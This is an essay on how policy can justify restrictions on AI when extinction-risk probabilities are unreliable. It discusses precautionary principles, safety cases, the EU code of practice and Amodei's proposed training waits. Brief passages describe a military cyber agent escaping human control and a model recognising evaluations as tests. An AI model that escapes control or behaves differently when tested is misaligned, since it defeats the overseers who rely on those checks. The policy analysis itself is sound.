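A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, while a private donor can act on a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, but extinction by AI has no precedents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics. No comparable theory describes how people might build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

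That leaves forecasters' own judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the skilled forecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons both groups gave were mostly speculation anyone might offer.

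A forecaster's record on other questions may not help either. Someone who never gives any event less than a 1 percent chance will greatly overestimate very rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take around 100 million forecasts, on questions ranging from likely to unlikely, to show that a perfect forecaster is better than this person. If both answered the same questions, all about rare events, about 1,000 forecasts would probably be enough. But even a good record on those questions might not carry over to an event unlike any of them.

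Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these probability estimates. They favour policies that would help across a range of estimates, including a negligible risk, and they put the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions. Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy.

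A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader also thought that a good policy should help if the risk is high, not only if it is negligible. This is a sound reply to their forecast about restrictions, but it doesn't refute their argument about freedom, because a government does need a better justification for forbidding something than for allowing it. That argument gives a moral reason to hesitate, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

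Another reader noticed that a single probability doesn't show how a policy would change the risk, which a government needs to know when choosing between policies. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of it killing everyone might be low. But that chance would be low only because people would act, so it would be a bad reason to do nothing. The problem is worse with AI because developers already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, and nobody knows how high the risk would be if they stopped.

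### Precautionary principles

Precautionary principles are rules for acting on a danger before the evidence is complete, and some of them don't use probabilities. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts that they have in common. A damage condition specifies how bad the possible harm must be, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence of it there must be, and a remedy specifies what to do when both conditions are met. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, calls for precautions even if science has not fully established how the cause produces the harm. That knowledge condition suits people who worry about AI but can't say exactly how it would cause harm.

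If the mere possibility of harm is enough to require action, a precautionary principle can forbid every option. Manson gives the example of cutting carbon dioxide emissions to prevent a climate catastrophe. The cuts might cause economic turmoil that ends in nuclear war, so the principle would both require and forbid them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same objection to strong precautionary principles, because regulations create risks of their own. Continuing to develop AI might lead to extinction, but a pause might let a dictatorship build superintelligent AI first.

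Philosophers have proposed versions of the principle that avoid this problem. Daniel Steel requires consistency: the principle can't recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. He meets this requirement by raising the knowledge condition. If there is credible scientific evidence for the climate catastrophe but only a far-fetched story about the nuclear war, the principle requires the cuts and doesn't forbid them. Steel also prefers the less costly of two equally effective precautions.

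Stephen Gardiner applies the principle only when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face a realistic possibility of an unacceptable outcome. In such cases, he thinks they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Narayanan and Kapoor have given good reasons to think that we lack reliable probabilities for AI, but it is more doubtful that people care little about the gains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and someone dying of one of them would care a great deal about a cure. People who raise the objection also doubt that extinction by AI is a realistic possibility, so Gardiner's rule gives them no reason to change their minds.

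Austin Bradford Hill ended his 1965 lecture on the causes of disease by arguing that more burdensome measures should require stronger evidence. He thought slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little would be lost if the drug turned out to be harmless. He wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up smoking. By this standard, someone could support safety tests for AI on evidence much too weak to justify stopping its development.

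### What to do about a vague danger

Even people who are convinced that a danger is real may not know how to prevent it. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that accounts of losing control of AI show that a catastrophe is conceivable but don't provide "action-relevant guidance." They think such accounts suggest that society can safely wait for clearer signs of danger. They describe a more specific danger, in which an AI agent that a military built for cyberattacks escapes human control and disrupts supplies of power, water and fuel.

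An online writer who discussed their complaint agreed with most of it but doubted that it was safe to wait. The writer argued that if people would most likely die from bioweapons, starvation or missiles, researchers should work out which of these is easiest to bring about and try to prevent it. The writer thought some scenarios might deserve action now, while others might deserve only attention until they become more plausible.

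Dubber and Lazar's own recommendations require less detail about the risk than their complaint suggests. They want infrastructure operators to divide their networks so that an intruder in the water system can't reach the power grid, and to keep manual controls and non-digital copies of critical records. They acknowledge that much of this is long-standing cybersecurity advice that operators often neglect because of the cost. These measures would also help against criminals and foreign spies, so an operator could adopt them without believing in rogue military agents.

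Their scenario makes the neglected advice more urgent and suggests a few special measures. For example, governments shouldn't give such agents to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to control them. But the catastrophe they describe could be much smaller than extinction. They define catastrophic risk broadly enough to include events like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed around 230,000 people. An account of how a disaster of that size could happen can guide a water company even if it doesn't show how AI could kill everyone.

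### Who has to prove what

Much of this dispute is about who has to produce the evidence. The Freethink professor put that burden on people who assert the risk. The opposing view is that developers should show that their systems are safe, so critics don't need to show how those systems would fail. Aviation regulators already require manufacturers to show that a new airliner is safe to fly, and don't require passengers to predict how it would crash.

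One way to meet this burden is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform led to 167 deaths. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described how AI developers could write safety cases. A developer could argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, or that it wouldn't cause one even if it could.

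A critic can defeat a safety case, the developer's argument that a model is safe, by finding a gap in it. If the only evidence that the model is trustworthy comes from tests it could recognise as tests, the critic can point this out without describing a catastrophe. The developer may still need to describe ways a catastrophe could happen, because arguing that safeguards would stop a dangerous model requires considering how the model might get past them. Such a list is less necessary for arguing that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, but that argument becomes less plausible as models become more capable.

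Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led a review of the accident, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

A regulator could also set the burden of proof so high that nobody can meet it. No developer can prove that a highly capable model will never do harm, and a critic who expects a superintelligent system to use methods nobody can imagine could reject any safety case. A regulator who doesn't want to ban the technology outright has to say beforehand what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, every safety case a developer offers could be rejected, just as a determined sceptic could reject every account of how AI could kill everyone.

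The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes developers responsible for working out how a risk could come about. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. Under that chapter, companies must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and must also look for other risks. For each risk they identify, they develop scenarios in which it happens, study the pathways that could lead to it, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

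Critics therefore don't have to supply a scenario before a company examines a danger. But a company that searches badly may miss a danger or choose scenarios its model is sure to pass. The code partly addresses this by asking for open-ended tests, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour.

If nobody can think of a way for a model to cause a catastrophe, a company required only to study risk scenarios would have none to study and could release the model. A company required to make a safety case would still need positive evidence that the model is safe. The EU code is somewhere between these two systems, because it uses risk scenarios but also requires companies to justify their conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable.

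### Measures that need a pathway and measures that don't

Knowing a pathway usually makes a precaution cheaper and more precise. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and leave most of their customers alone. A measure that needs no pathway can help against dangers nobody has foreseen, but it also burdens more people whose work is harmless. This table sorts some of the main proposals:

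| Measure | What people need to know for it to work | Does it need a known pathway? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Which sequences could be used in a weapon | Yes |
| Dividing networks and keeping manual controls | Which services people can't do without | Only in broad outline |
| Outside testing of models | Which abilities and behaviour are worrying | Partly, though open-ended tests can reveal new dangers |
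| Independent evaluators inside AI companies | How the company trains and uses its models | No |
| A wait before using a new model to build the next | Whether the new model is much more capable | No, though people must know how to use the time |
| Power to block a training run | What counts as too risky | Yes if the government must show danger, no if the developer must show safety |
| A general pause | Whether the danger outweighs the costs of stopping | No, but it needs the strongest overall case |

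On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for leading AI companies. Most of its measures can be used without knowing how AI would cause a disaster. His five principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. The government could also block training it considered too risky. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

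Another principle is a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14-day wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls Amodei's offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He thinks the driver should stop, and compares Amodei's offer to slowing to 85 km/h. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level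 of ability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

Häggström's comparison is a reply to the practical version of the objection, because a driver in fog has good reason to brake even without a map. But it makes stopping look as if it has almost no downside, and it leaves out other drivers who might keep going. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to lose its benefits. RAND's Michael Vermeer, whose team couldn't rule out extinction, also advises against a halt. He thinks AI's benefits are too great to give up to protect against such an uncertain danger, and prefers measures such as AI safety research and better monitoring for pandemics.

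Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A pause would allow more time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about how long safety research will take and what China would do, and neither of them needs a detailed account of how extinction would happen to make his case.

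David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios. The term means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit, for example to keep out smaller competitors. In October Sacks had objected more specifically to an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, but that the threshold would eventually include most of Silicon Valley.

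The charge that a safety rule mainly burdens competitors who can't afford to comply is harder to dismiss when the rule doesn't depend on knowing how a catastrophe would happen. If a rule names a danger, such as a model that helps people make a virus, outsiders can check whether the rule addresses it. It is harder to tell whether a rule that only requires waiting or extensive auditing would prevent a catastrophe. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by raising the threshold at which rules apply as the most advanced models improve, and by letting independent experts choose the tests.

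Anthropic's interest in the law is poor evidence that the law would fail. In September, Sacks told Amodei that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). That is true, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. This could explain why Anthropic has adopted a wait of only two weeks while asking for a law that would make everyone wait two or three months. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, so its competitors may have to decide for themselves how long to wait.
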